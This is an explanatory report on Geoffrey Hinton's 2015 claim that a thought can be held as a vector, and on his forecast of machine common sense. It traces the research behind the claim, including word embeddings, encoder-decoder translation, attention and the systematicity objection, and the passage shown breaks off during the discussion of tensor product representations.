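# Geoffrey Hinton's 2015 "thought vectors" claim and his forecast of machine common sense

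## What Hinton claimed and what he predicted

In May 2015 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told the *Guardian* that a machine can hold a thought as a vector, an ordered list of numbers he called a "thought vector", and that machines built on this principle would have common sense within about a decade. Artificial intelligence researchers had long disagreed about how a machine should represent thoughts. Many early researchers thought that an intelligent machine would work on symbolic expressions, built from discrete symbols by explicit rules, much as a logician writes out a proof. Hinton had favored neural networks since he went to Edinburgh as a graduate student in 1972, as he recalled in a 2024 interview with the University of Edinburgh. A neural network is a program made of many simple units that pass numbers to one another along connections of adjustable strength. Nobody writes its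 rules by hand. During training, backpropagation compares the network's output with the correct one and adjusts the strength of each connection slightly to reduce the error.

Hinton was 67 at the time. He was a professor at the University of Toronto and, from 2013, a part-time researcher at Google, according to a profile in the University of Toronto Magazine. His recent successes were mostly in perception. In 2012 he and two students had won a major image recognition contest, and Android phones used speech recognition that he and his students had developed. His claim about thought vectors concerned language and reasoning, where neural networks had been much less successful.

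The interview bundles together three claims:

- A vector can hold a thought.
- Reasoning is a sequence of such vectors.
- Machines will have common sense within about a decade, which means by about May 2025.

Hinton's claim about thought vectors and his forecast of machine common sense could each be true without the other. If somebody had built a machine with common sense out of logical formulas in 2024, the forecast would have come true without supporting the claim about vectors. Vectors could also be a good medium for thought even if common sense took another fifty years.

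Hinton meant that a vector, or list of numbers, should capture what a sentence expresses in a form that a network can calculate with. This is a stronger claim than saying that a vector can store a sentence, which is trivial because replacing each letter with its position in the alphabet already produces such a vector.

### The Reddit session of November 2014

Hinton had made the claims about representation and reasoning half a year before the interview, in a public question session on Reddit in November 2014, according to KDnuggets' *Geoff Hinton AMA* (2014). There he attacked what he considered a fallacy of traditional AI, the assumption that a thought in the brain must resemble an expression in Lisp, a programming language of nested symbol lists that symbolic AI researchers favored. He argued that people can tell each other what they are thinking by producing a string of words that would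 normally give rise to the thought, but that this does not make the thought itself a string of symbols in some unambiguous inner language. He said the new translation networks had shown how much can be achieved by treating a thought as a "big state vector". He credited the psychologist Jay McClelland with pushing this view decades earlier, when computers were far too small to demonstrate it.

The "state" here is the hidden state of a recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time. After each word, the network combines the numbers for that word with the numbers carried over from earlier words and passes the result to the next step. These carried-over numbers are called the hidden state because they are neither the network's input nor its output. In Hinton's view, a thought is a state of this kind, and reasoning is moving from one state to the next. He said this of all thought,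 including thought in brains, so his claim is bolder than the engineering claim that vectors are useful for building translation software.

Hinton expected traditional researchers to be horrified. He therefore asked them to commit to a clearly decidable prediction of something these networks would never learn to do. Otherwise, he complained, critics would answer every advance with a new reason why it did not really count. That demand seems fair, but his own forecast the following May does not quite meet it, because he gave no test for "common sense".

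In the same session, according to KDnuggets' *Geoffrey Hinton talks about Deep Learning, Google and Everything*, Hinton brought up the Neural Turing Machine, a network with a separate memory that researchers at the London company DeepMind had trained to sort lists. He wrote that it was the first time he had believed deep learning (training networks with many layers) would manage real reasoning in the not too distant future. His confidence in machine reasoning was therefore still recent when he predicted in 2015 that machines would have common sense within a decade.

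### Word vectors and their arithmetic

The idea is easiest to understand with single words, for which vectors had already proved useful by 2015. The crudest way to turn words into numbers is to give each word a list as long as the dictionary, with a one in that word's position and zeros everywhere else. The list identifies the word but contains no information about how it is used. All words are equally far apart, so "cat" is no closer to "dog" than to "Tuesday".

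A word vector, also called an embedding, is a shorter list of numbers that a program learns from text without being told what any word means. The program starts with arbitrary numbers for each word, uses them to predict which words will appear nearby, and adjusts them when it predicts badly. Words that appear near similar words have to support similar predictions, so their vectors become similar.

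One can picture a vector as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four words have only two dimensions each:

| Word | Vector |
| --- | --- |
| France | (1, 0) |
| Italy | (4, 0) |
| Paris | (1, 5) |
| Rome | (4, 5) |

Here the first number happens to distinguish the two countries, and the second distinguishes a capital from a country. Subtracting France from Paris, number by number, gives (0, 5), the step from a country to its capital. Adding that step to Italy gives (4, 5), which is Rome. The calculation produces the answer to "Paris is to France as what is to Italy?" without any stored fact of the form "Rome is the capital of Italy".

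Real word vectors have hundreds of numbers, as Datanami's *Can Thought Vectors Deliver Human-Level Reasoning?* (2019) explains, and a single number seldom has a neat meaning like "capital". The sum also never lands exactly on a word, so the program takes the nearest one. If Rome were at (4.3, 4.6) in the example, the sum would miss it by 0.5, but Paris would still be 3 away and Italy 5, so the program would still choose Rome.

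Tomas Mikolov and colleagues made this arithmetic famous in 2013. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, they described, citing earlier work, how the vector for "King" minus "Man" plus "Woman" is closest to "Queen". Later that year, in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, they gave an example with capitals, in which "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France" is closest to "Paris". Their method could train on more than 100 billion words in a day on one machine.

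Hinton had seen the effect earlier but had not published it. In a July 2008 email to a correspondent at Brown University, which he later posted online, he described vectors of 100 numbers for some 17,000 words. He and his collaborators could make no sense of the individual numbers, but the vectors could do analogies "in a very dumb way". The procedure took the difference between the first two words, added it to the third, and picked the closest word not already in the question. Given "is", "was" and "are", it returned "were". He added a rueful note above the exchange, saying in effect that people with a good idea should publish it.

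The rule about skipping words already in the question matters more than it seems to. The sum is exactly as far from "Italy" as "Paris" is from "France". When that distance is small, the word nearest the sum may well be "Italy" itself, and only the rule prevents it from being the answer. The arithmetic is therefore good evidence that *some* relations of meaning correspond to roughly constant steps in the space, but weaker evidence that the whole space is as orderly as the four invented cities.

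That evidence is also about words, and a thought usually takes a sentence. Adding up word vectors will not produce a thought vector, because a sum ignores order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would have the same vector. Mikolov and colleagues themselves noted that word vectors cannot represent idioms whose meaning is not a composition of their words. Hinton saw the missing piece as the kind of translation network that Sutskever, Vinyals and Le had built at Google and described in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014), which reads a whole sentence in order and turns it into one vector.

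### The talk at the Royal Society

Hinton gave a fuller account of thought vectors on 22 May 2015, as keynote speaker at a machine learning conference in London. Over 150 delegates from industry, academia, government and the media attended, according to the Royal Society's event page, *Machine learning* (2015). The Royal Society's *Machine learning Conference report* is a summary, not a transcript, but it contains both of the older claims. According to the report, the network's hidden units develop a "state vector" as it reads an English sentence, and this vector represents the thought the sentence expresses. One can then convert a text into a sequence of such vectors and try to model why one set of vectors leads to another, which Hinton called "natural reasoning".

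In a passage of the speech that Datanami quotes, Hinton also gave the idea a commercial use. If a vector captures the meaning of a sentence, Google can search for what a document says without relying on its words. He then proposed turning every sentence of a document into a vector and training on the sequence, which he said old-fashioned AI could never do. A logical program moves from premises to conclusion by rules that somebody wrote, whereas Hinton's network would have to learn from a great many documents which kinds of thought tend to follow others.

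He also said that understanding documents at a human level would probably take human-level resources. The brain has trillions of connections and the largest networks then had billions, a gap of "a few orders of magnitude" that he trusted hardware engineers to close. The Society's summary gives no date for this and no forecast about common sense. But the gap fits the decade he had given the newspaper if networks doubled in size every year, because ten doublings is about a thousandfold increase, enough to go from billions to trillions. It would be a guess to say that Hinton reasoned this way.

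### How firm the forecast is

The ten-year figure comes from journalists' paraphrase, but it is safe to use. According to eTeknix's *AI to Develop “Common Sense” Within a Decade According to Google*, machines could have common sense within ten years. Android Authority's *Google is on the brink of AI capable of natural conversation* (2015), from 22 May, gives "within a decade", as does Basta (2015) in *SEO Implications of Google’s Thought Vectors*, a marketing firm's blog post whose link to the interview is dated 21 May 2015. Digital Trends gives "the next few years", but its article also credits IBM's Watson computer to Intel and describes thought vectors as probabilities that a machine assigns to words.

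These outlets wrote independently, but all worked from the same interview, so their agreement shows that they read the same number there, not how Hinton phrased it. eTeknix quotes him as saying "Basically, they'll have common sense", with no date inside the quotation marks. The outlets also differ on the strength of the prediction: eTeknix and Android Authority write that machines *could* have common sense by then, while Basta writes of Google being *able* to provide it. "Common sense within about a decade" is a fair statement of the forecast. The wording doesn't support anything more exact, such as a verdict that depends on whether a system appeared in April or July 2025.

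It is less clear what Hinton meant by common sense. The reports mention it alongside a capacity for logic, natural conversation and even flirtation, but none describes a test that a machine would have to pass. He was also not always willing to give dates. He replied "Yes, eventually" when a reader of the University of Toronto Magazine asked whether a machine would ever understand from reading Anna Karenina what Anna felt before she fell in front of the train.

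### Reception in 2015

Most of the press treated the interview as a story about talking computers. Android Authority illustrated it with the film *Her*, in which a man falls in love with his software. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Just Around The Corner?*, Reid (2015) joked about introducing a robot girlfriend to one's parents, but she also quoted the claim by Hinton most relevant to this report, "I think you can capture a thought by a vector." Hinton had invited some of this treatment by saying that he saw no reason why a computer should not be like a friend.

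Krumins (2015) took the technical side more seriously and presented thought vectors as a possible way out of a long deadlock in language processing. However, he explained them as a set of numbers for every word, which is a word vector. His example of something a trained dog cannot do, "sit is to chair as blank is to bed", is the sort of puzzle that Mikolov's arithmetic had been solving for two years. Readers of the article would have thought the established part was new and missed the step from words to whole sentences, on which Hinton's case depended.

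Specialists in language were interested but more reserved. Christopher Manning, a computational linguist at Stanford, wrote a December 2015 essay that later appeared as Nautilus' *Last Words* (2017). He said deep learning had cut error rates dramatically in speech and vision, but its gains in higher-level language processing were more modest, and most of them came from word vectors rather than from deep networks as such. He wanted more work on how a system builds the meaning of a new sentence from its parts. He did see the power of deep systems beginning to show in machine translation.

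## How a translation network led Hinton to thought vectors

### The family-tree network of 1986

Hinton had worked on learned vectors for almost thirty years before he spoke of thought vectors. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) described a small network that learned a vector for each of 24 people in two invented families, one English and one Italian. The two family trees had the same shape. Twelve relations, such as father, aunt and nephew, connected the people in 104 facts of the form "Colin has mother Victoria". The network received the first person and the relation and had to produce the second person.

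Each person had a separate input unit, so any two people were equally different in the input. The 24 input units for people fed into six units, whose activity served as the person's vector, and the 12 units for relations fed into another six. Further layers combined the two vectors and activated one or more of 24 output units, one for each possible answer. Backpropagation adjusted all the connections together, including those that produced the vectors.

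After training, Hinton could interpret some of the six units. One distinguished the English from the Italians. Another tracked a person's generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and another tracked the branch of the family. Nothing in the input mentioned nationality, generation or branch, but all three help to predict the answers. None of the units encoded the person's sex, probably because the relation already determines the sex of the answer, as "aunt" does.

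Features like these allow what Hinton called micro-inferences, in which some features of the person and the relation make some features of the answer more likely. For example, Colin's vector encodes that he is English and in the youngest generation, and an aunt is a woman one generation up. That narrows his possible aunts to Margaret, Victoria and Jennifer, and other micro-inferences have to exclude Victoria, his mother. A symbolic program would apply a stored rule, for instance that an aunt is a parent's sister or a parent's brother's wife, but Hinton's network contained only connection strengths.

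Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts and tested it on the other four. He did this twice from different random starting points, and the network got all four right in one run and three in the other. It could not have found the answers by memorizing which people appeared together, because the person in each test question had never appeared with the correct answer in training. Eight test answers are a very small sample, and the network generalized poorly when many facts were missing from its training. But the experiment showed that a network could learn its own vectors and use them to infer facts it had never been given.

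In the same year, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) presented the training method in *Nature*. In *Geoffrey Hinton interview*, recorded for an online course, Hinton recalled that he had guessed the psychologist Stuart Sutherland would be one of the referees and had explained the work to him at length. Sutherland was impressed that the network learned small vectors for words and that people could make sense of their individual features.

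### How the translation network works

The family network always took one person and one relation as input, but sentences vary in length, and a translation often differs from the original in word count and word order. Sutskever and colleagues handled this by joining two recurrent networks, an encoder that turns the English sentence into a vector and a decoder that turns the vector into French. Both were long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, which have memory cells that can keep information over many steps.

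The vector *v* is the encoder's hidden state after it has read the whole English sentence. It has 8,000 numbers, two for each of the 4,000 memory cells, whether the sentence has five words or fifty. The decoder starts with *v* as its own hidden state and computes a probability for each of the 80,000 French words in its vocabulary. The program picks a word and feeds it back in, and the decoder computes probabilities for the next word. This continues until the program picks the end-of-sentence marker.

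The probability of a whole translation is the product of the probabilities of its words:

p(translation | English sentence) = ∏ₜ p(wordₜ | *v*, word₁, …, wordₜ₋₁)

The sign ∏ₜ means "multiply over all positions *t*", and the vertical bar means "given". Suppose the English sentence is "the cat sleeps" and the candidate translation is "le chat dort". The decoder gives "le" a probability of 0.5 as the first word, "chat" 0.4 after "le", and "dort" 0.5 after "le chat". The translation then has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1. (The end marker would count as a fourth word, which the example leaves out.)

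The English words do not appear on the right-hand side of the formula. The decoder has only *v* and the preceding French words, so any information it uses about the English sentence must come through the 8,000 numbers in *v*. This is why Hinton could treat *v* as the thought the sentence expresses.

Choosing the most likely word at each step does not always give the most likely sentence, because a likely first word can lead to unlikely ones. The program therefore kept up to 12 partial translations at a time, extended each one, and discarded the least likely results.

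### Training and results

Training determines what *v* contains, so nobody has to specify it. The encoder receives an English sentence, the decoder receives the correct French translation, and the error travels back from the decoder's outputs through the whole model, as *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) describes. If the decoder gave "chat" a probability of only 0.4, backpropagation calculates how each connection in the decoder should change to raise it. It then calculates how each of the 8,000 numbers in *v* should have been different, and how the encoder's connections should change to produce such numbers. Raising the probability of "chat" from 0.4 to 0.8 would double the probability of the example translation, from 0.1 to 0.2.

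Sutskever and colleagues trained their networks on 12 million sentence pairs, containing 304 million English words and 348 million French ones. Each network had 384 million adjustable numbers and took about ten days to train on a machine with eight graphics processors. They scored the translations with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises with the number of short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. Their main competitor was a phrase-based system, which translates by looking up and rearranging stored phrases.

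| System | BLEU score |
| --- | --- |
| One network | 30.59 |
| Phrase-based system | 33.30 |
| Five networks combined | 34.81 |
| Phrase-based system, with its candidates re-ranked by five networks | 36.5 |
| Best earlier result on the same test | 37.0 |

Five separately trained networks together beat the phrase-based system, 34.81 to 33.30, the first time a purely neural system had done so on a large translation task. This was impressive for a first attempt with a small vocabulary and almost no built-in knowledge of language. But a single network scored nearly three points below the phrase-based system. Each of the five networks had a different *v* for the sentence, so it is a slight exaggeration to say that one vector produced the winning translations.

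I would put more weight on the vectors themselves. Sutskever and colleagues plotted the hidden states for several phrases and found that they clustered by meaning, even where the meaning depended mainly on word order. Changing a sentence from active to passive moved its vector little. A thought vector should behave this way, with "dog bites man" far from "man bites dog" and close to "man is bitten by dog". But the evidence is a plot of a few chosen phrases, not a measurement over many sentences.

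One of their findings is harder to reconcile with the idea that *v* is simply the thought. The network did much better when it read the English sentence backwards, scoring 30.6 instead of 25.9. They had no complete explanation, but suspected that reversal helps training because it puts the first English words right next to the first French words. A sentence has the same content in either direction, so how much of that content reached *v* depended heavily on the word order used in training.

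### Why Hinton expected a language-independent vector

Sutskever and colleagues translated only from English to French. In the Reddit session, Hinton predicted that each language would have one encoder and one decoder, trained so that every encoder worked with every decoder. Translating among 25 languages would then take 25 encoders and 25 decoders, instead of a separate system for each of the 600 ordered pairs of languages.

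This arrangement pushes the vector to be independent of language. A vector used only by a French decoder can carry details specific to French, such as whether "you" should be "tu" or "vous". If the same vector also has to work for Turkish and Polish decoders, it must carry everything those decoders use, in a form that all of them can read. Hinton's example was a Dutch sentence with translations in 25 languages. Errors from all 25 decoders could train the Dutch encoder. He compared this to having 25-way stereo on the thought.

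It is a good argument, but in 2014 it was a prediction about networks that nobody had yet trained on that scale. By 2017 Hinton presented the prediction as part of the definition. His slides for a talk in Toronto, *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*, describe a thought vector as a big pattern of neural activity that is independent of language.

### What translation leaves out

The network's success doesn't establish Hinton's conclusion, because good translation shows only that *v* carries what translation needs, which may be less than a whole thought. For example, anybody who understands the sentence "She left the glass on the edge of the table, and the cat jumped up" expects that the glass may fall. But a network can translate it into good French without anything in *v* about falling or breaking, because the French sentence doesn't mention them either.

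Translating some sentences requires everyday knowledge, since the gender of a French pronoun can depend on what it refers to. But such cases hardly affect an average score over ordinary sentences. BLEU also measures overlap with the words of a human translation, not understanding, so a small gain is weak evidence of how much meaning the translation kept.

The vectors in the family-tree network contained nationality and generation but not sex, because the task required only the first two. By the same reasoning, training on translation should produce vectors that contain what helps translation. For the vectors to contain the rest of a thought, the network would need to be trained on a task that requires it.

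### Skip-Thought Vectors

Predicting what comes next in a story is one such task. In *Skip-Thought Vectors*, Kiros, Zhu and colleagues (2015) trained an encoder to turn a sentence into a vector. From that vector, one decoder had to produce the previous sentence and another the next one. Hinton suggested the name "skip-thought vectors". In one of their examples, "I could see the cat on the steps" comes between "I got back home" and "This was strange". Training rewards the encoder for storing the words of its own sentence only where they help to predict the neighboring sentences. In the glass example, a vector that made breakage more likely would help to predict a next sentence about picking up the pieces.

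The training text was 11,038 books by unpublished authors, mostly fiction, with 74 million sentences. Kiros and colleagues trained two models for about two weeks each. Each model produced vectors of 2,400 numbers, and joining the two gave vectors of 4,800. They froze the encoders and tested the vectors on eight tasks, training only a simple linear model on top for each task. This is a fairer test of the vectors than translation, because there is no powerful decoder to make up for information that is hard to extract.

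For the first task, people had rated how closely related two sentences were, from 1 to 5. Predictions from the combined vectors correlated at 0.858 with the human ratings, against 0.841 for the best entry in a 2014 competition, where many systems relied on hand-designed features. A network that used grammatical trees did slightly better, at 0.868. Results on the other tasks were mixed. Accuracy in identifying paraphrases was 73.0% with the vectors, compared with 77.4% for the best published system. Accuracy in classifying film reviews as positive or negative was 76.5%, compared with 79.4% for a well-tuned method that mostly counts words.

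The individual errors are more informative than the averages:

| How the two sentences differ | Human rating | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active or passive voice, for a man at the wheel of a car | 5 | 4.9 |
| "Acrobatics" or "tricks", done by somebody on a motorcycle | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Doing tricks on a motorcycle, or "tricking a person" who is on one | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| "Nobody" or "someone" as the cook who fills a pot | 3.5 | 4.2 |

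The model handled the passive voice well, but gave "tricking a person" the same score as a near-paraphrase. The vectors evidently captured what a sentence was about better than who did what to whom. This may be partly due to the linear model on top, but at minimum the distinction was hard to extract from the vectors.

Kiros and colleagues also had the model write a story by repeatedly generating the next sentence and adding it to the text. This comes close to Hinton's "natural reasoning", in which one thought leads to another. They said the result read like a novel, though a nonsensical one. Its characters grab hands, tremble and feel betrayed, but no event leads to the next. So in 2015 a network could learn useful sentence vectors from continuous text, but it could not yet use them to produce a coherent line of thought.

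### The argument against inner symbols

Translation also mattered to Hinton because it should have been ideal for his opponents. Hinton pointed out in his 2017 slides that the input and output are both strings of symbols and that linguists already know a lot of the rules. He called it "utterly crazy" to turn the sentence into a big pattern of activity and then back into symbols. If that approach worked, even a task that begins and ends with symbols does not need symbolic expressions in the middle.

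Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio drew this conclusion in *Nature* a week after the *Guardian* interview. In logic, they argued, a symbol has no internal structure that matters. It is either the same as another symbol or different, and reasoning depends entirely on rules that somebody has to choose well. Vectors can be more or less similar, so what a network learns about one carries over to others like it. The success of such a simple translation method made them doubt that understanding a sentence involves anything like symbolic expressions and inference rules. They thought everyday reasoning was more likely to consist of many simultaneous analogies, each making a conclusion a little more plausible.

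Hinton called a 2015 talk on inner symbols "Aetherial Symbols", after the aether, the invisible medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed in because they thought light waves had to travel through something. He thought symbolic AI researchers had made a similar mistake by assuming that because symbols go into a person and symbols come out, there must be symbols in between.

He gave the fullest version of the argument in a podcast interview, Theory and Practice's *Geoffrey Hinton on the Exploration of Thought* (2022). Telling somebody which of your neurons are active would be useless, because their brain is wired differently. So people describe their inner states indirectly, by referring to things in the world that would normally cause or result from them. Somebody who reports seeing pink elephants is describing the state that pink elephants would normally cause, not anything pink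 in the brain. Somebody who says they are angry is describing a state that would normally lead to hurting someone.

According to Hinton, thoughts are special because people can describe a thought both by the words that would normally cause it, which he had already mentioned on Reddit, and by the words it causes a person to say. Neither set of words has to resemble the thought, any more than a pink elephant has to resemble a brain state. In his 2017 slides, he made the point more extravagantly: "Sentences are not even the shadows of thoughts".

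Hinton also answered people who feel sure that they think in sentences. People can use words correctly, he argued, and still be quite wrong about how the words work. His example was a large number of metal rods thrown in the air and frozen as they tumble. Most people expect about as many rods to be within one degree of vertical as within one degree of horizontal. There are over a hundred times as many near horizontal, because a horizontal rod can point in any compass direction, but there is only one vertical line. If people can be this wrong about "vertical" and "horizontal", their impression of what a thought is made of is not strong evidence.

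I find this convincing as a reply to one argument for inner symbols, the argument from how thoughts seem and how people report them. It doesn't rule out inner symbols, because a thought that words normally cause could also have parts that correspond to those words, arranged by something like grammar. The translation network turns one string into another without anybody having built symbolic expressions into it. That is good evidence that designers need not supply them, at least for translation, but weaker evidence about brains, which may work differently, and about what structure the network had learned to build inside its vectors.

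### How Hinton restated the view after large language models

Hinton kept the core of the claim as large language models gave him better examples. *Deep Learning for AI* (Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, 2021), the printed version of their Turing Award lecture, again contrasted symbols for communication with vectors for thinking. A network converts the symbols it receives into vectors and learns to fill in the vectors for missing symbols. They traced this idea from the 1986 work on toy data to BERT, a language model that Google had trained to predict missing words. If "Tuesday" and "Thursday" have similar vectors, they will have similar effects on the rest of the network, so the network automatically generalizes from one to the other. They suggested that people reason mainly by quick analogies of this kind and that step-by-step logic developed much later.

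They were more cautious about deliberate reasoning. They wrote that deep learning was still in its infancy on tasks that need a conscious sequence of steps. Hinton had been more optimistic in 2015, when he expected sequences of thought vectors to provide a model of reasoning fairly soon.

The 2014 translation network used one vector for a whole sentence, whereas the later models that Bengio, LeCun and Hinton described have a vector for each word or word fragment and use attention to adjust it to the context. In the 2022 interview with Theory and Practice, seven months before the release of ChatGPT, Hinton accordingly spoke of vectors in the plural. He said that words exist only at the input and output, and that "Inside, it's all big vectors." He dismissed the idea of an inner language of thought as nonsense.

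In that interview, Hinton described a thought as a state that a string of words might have caused and that might cause him to add more words to the string. A language model's vectors fit this description well, since the model computes them from a text and uses them to predict the next word. It is unclear whether this helps his case about human thought, because the description would also fit a system that had symbols inside.

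Hinton had also come to think that a pattern of activity cannot hold everything a person has in mind. He told Theory and Practice that the hidden state of a recurrent network has too little capacity to remember much of the recent past. His example was "John dislikes Bill, because he was rude to Mary", which contains the smaller sentence "he was rude to Mary". He thought the brain should use the same neurons to process the smaller sentence and the whole one, so it has to store the main sentence elsewhere in the meantime. He proposed "fast weights", connection strengths that change and fade quickly and so serve as a short-term memory. He had given his first talk on this in 1973. On this account, a thought is still not a string of symbols, but part of what it depends on is stored in the connections rather than in the vector of activity.

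## Can a vector hold a thought? The objections and the evidence

Before Hinton spoke to the *Guardian*, critics had said that a hidden state is too small to hold everything a sentence might express. Others had argued since the 1980s that the main problem was structure rather than size, because a thought has parts related in definite ways, and a list of numbers seems unable to represent those parts and relations.

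### Mooney's protest and the trouble with long sentences

On 26 June 2014, Raymond Mooney, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, gave the opening talk at a workshop on semantic parsing, the conversion of sentences into logical formulas or similar structures. ACL's *Workshop Program* (2014) lists the talk as "Semantic Parsing: Past, Present, and Future". People remember it for one line, which *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) quotes: "You can't cram the meaning of a whole ... sentence into a single ... vector!" The dots replace two masked swear words.

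The objection applies to any vector of fixed size. *What are the Goals of Distributional Semantics?* (2020) gives an extreme example, arguing that it would be absurd to use vectors of the same size for a five-word sentence and for all of English Wikipedia.

In *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation*, Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014) found that an encoder-decoder network translating English into French through a single vector did worse on longer sentences, as Mooney's complaint would predict. The network scored 20.99 BLEU on sentences of 10 to 20 words, but only 13.92 on sentences of all lengths. A phrase-based system's score did not drop in this way; it was 32.00 on the short sentences and 33.30 overall. Cho and colleagues suspected that the network lost some of a long sentence's topics to keep others.

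One example is a long sentence about how a state can guarantee access to licensed marijuana while banning cannabis businesses near schools and playgrounds. The network's French translation means roughly that preventive questions arise about balancing the rights of the child within the limits of a blood-collection company. The translation is fluent and retains traces of children, businesses and limits, but it loses the meaning of the original.

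The experiment doesn't show that the vector had run out of capacity. Cho and colleagues trained only on sentences of up to 30 words, so longer ones were also unfamiliar. Their network had 1,000 hidden units, far fewer than the Google network built by Sutskever and colleagues, who were surprised to find that theirs had little difficulty with long sentences when it read them backwards. Size and training clearly mattered, but *Deep Recurrent Models with Fast-Forward Connections for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) found that even a much deeper encoder and decoder did worse on long sentences than a network that used attention.

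### How attention removed the single summary vector

Attention lets the decoder go back to the input. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) kept a vector for every English word instead of only the final vector. Two recurrent networks read the sentence, one forwards and one backwards, and the program joined their hidden states at each word. Each vector therefore describes one word in the context of the words on both sides.

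Before the decoder produces a French word, a small network gives each English word a relevance score. The program turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1 and takes a weighted sum of the vectors:

cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼhⱼ

Here *hⱼ* is the vector for English word *j*, *αᵢⱼ* is its weight while the decoder is choosing French word *i*, and *cᵢ* is the resulting mixture. Suppose the sentence is "the cat sleeps", the decoder is about to write "chat", and the three scores are 0, 2 and 0. Raising the number e to the power of each score gives 1, 7.4 and 1, and dividing by their total gives weights of about 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The mixture is mostly the vector for "cat". The weights change for the next French word, and "sleeps" can then have the largest weight.

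Backpropagation trains the scoring along with the rest of the network, so nobody has to label which words correspond. Soft weights also suit translation because a translated word can depend on several source words. The "l'" in French "l'homme" depends on both "the" and "man", and the network learned to weight both.

The gain was large:

| Longest training sentence | BLEU with one summary vector | BLEU with attention |
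| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 words | 13.93 | 21.50 |
| 50 words | 17.82 | 26.75 |

The attention network trained on sentences of up to 30 words beat the single-vector network trained on sentences of up to 50, so unfamiliar length can't fully explain the earlier failures. The better of the two attention networks showed no decline even on sentences of 50 words or more. With longer training it scored 28.45, still below the phrase-based system's 33.30. On sentences containing only words in its vocabulary, it scored slightly higher than the phrase-based system (36.15 to 35.63).

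Bahdanau and colleagues posted this work in September 2014, the same month as the Google translation paper. Researchers had thus begun to move away from the single summary vector eight months before Hinton made it famous. Large language models (LLMs) go further and keep a vector for every token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) at every layer of the network, so the number of vectors grows with the text. An LLM with 25 layers computes 500 vectors for a text of 20 tokens and 1,000 for a text of 40.

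Mooney was therefore right about the engineering, but his complaint applies only to using a *single* vector. The networks that replaced that design still compute entirely with vectors between input and output, and nobody went back to logical formulas to get past the bottleneck.

### Cramming 1,568 tokens into one vector

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) tested how much one vector could hold without the limits of an encoder. They froze all the weights of a trained LLM and placed one extra vector in front of a text. They then used backpropagation to adjust only that vector until the LLM, given the vector, could reproduce the text with at least 99% of the tokens correct.

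Simple arithmetic suggests that there is plenty of room. A vector of 2,048 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, has 32,768 bits. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 128,256 takes about 17 bits, so the vector could in principle specify some 1,930 tokens. In practice, the capacity depended heavily on the model:

| Model | Tokens recovered from one vector, books | Tokens recovered, random words |
| --- | --- | --- |
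| Pythia-160M | 80 | 65 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 316 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 792 |

The largest model did equally well on fan fiction that appeared online after its training, so it wasn't reproducing books it had memorized. Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and 16 vectors were enough for 7,168 tokens with the one-billion-parameter Llama. An average Wikipedia sentence has about 25 words, so the claim that one vector is too small for a sentence is wrong about capacity.

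But storing a text is different from using its meaning. Kuratov and colleagues had to run a separate optimization for every text, whereas Hinton's encoder was supposed to produce the vector just by reading. Encoders that do read a text compress it without loss only about tenfold, and no known encoder produces the vectors that hold 1,568 tokens.

The clearest warning is that one vector can hold a string of 792 tokens of unrelated words, which expresses no thought. Similarly, a compressed computer file can contain a whole novel, but it can't support any inference about the plot until somebody unpacks it. Kuratov and colleagues say that the semantic properties of their vectors remain largely unclear, so the experiment answers Mooney's objection about quantity but not about meaning.

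### Why a thought needs roles

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made a more fundamental objection in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They held that mental representations have combinatorial structure, as sentences do, meaning that the content of a whole depends on the contents of its parts and how they are combined. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. This is to be expected if both thoughts consist of the same parts in different places, but it would be a coincidence if each thought were a separate, unstructured pattern.

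*Systematicity redux* summarizes their argument as a dilemma for neural networks. If networks can't explain why thoughts come in such families, they are inadequate as a theory of the mind. If they explain it by building a language of thought out of neurons, they are not an alternative to one. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus similarly argued in 1998 that a network could behave like a symbol system only by implementing one.

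For example, if the vector for "cats" is (1, 2) and the vector for "dogs" is (3, 1), their sum is (4, 3) whether cats chase dogs or dogs chase cats. Adding the verb's vector doesn't help, because it is the same in both sentences. Similarly, the skip-thought vectors of 2015 failed to distinguish doing tricks on a motorcycle from tricking somebody who is on one.

Paul Smolensky, one of the researchers behind the 2026 study below, had proposed a solution by 1990, the tensor product representation. Each word gets multiplied by a second vector for its role before anything is added. Let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). Multiplying every number of the word by every number of the role gives a small table, or matrix, and the matrix for the sentence is the sum:

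| Sentence | Subject part | Object part | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cats chase dogs | [[1,0],[2,0]] | [[0,3],[0,1]] | [[1,3],[2,1]] |
| Dogs chase cats | [[3,0],[1,0]] | [[0,1],[0,2]] | [[3,1],[1,2]] |

The sums now differ, and the words can be recovered from them. Multiplying the first matrix by the subject vector (1, 0) gives its first column, (1, 2), which is the vector for "cats". A matrix is still a list of numbers. Written in a row, the two sentences are (1, 3, 2, 1) and (3, 1, 1, 2), so a vector can record who chases whom.

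One can edit such a thought by subtracting "dogs as object" from the first matrix and adding "cats as object". The result, [[1,1],[2,2]], represents cats chasing cats. This is the same arithmetic that turns "Paris" into "Rome", applied to a word in a role instead of a word alone.

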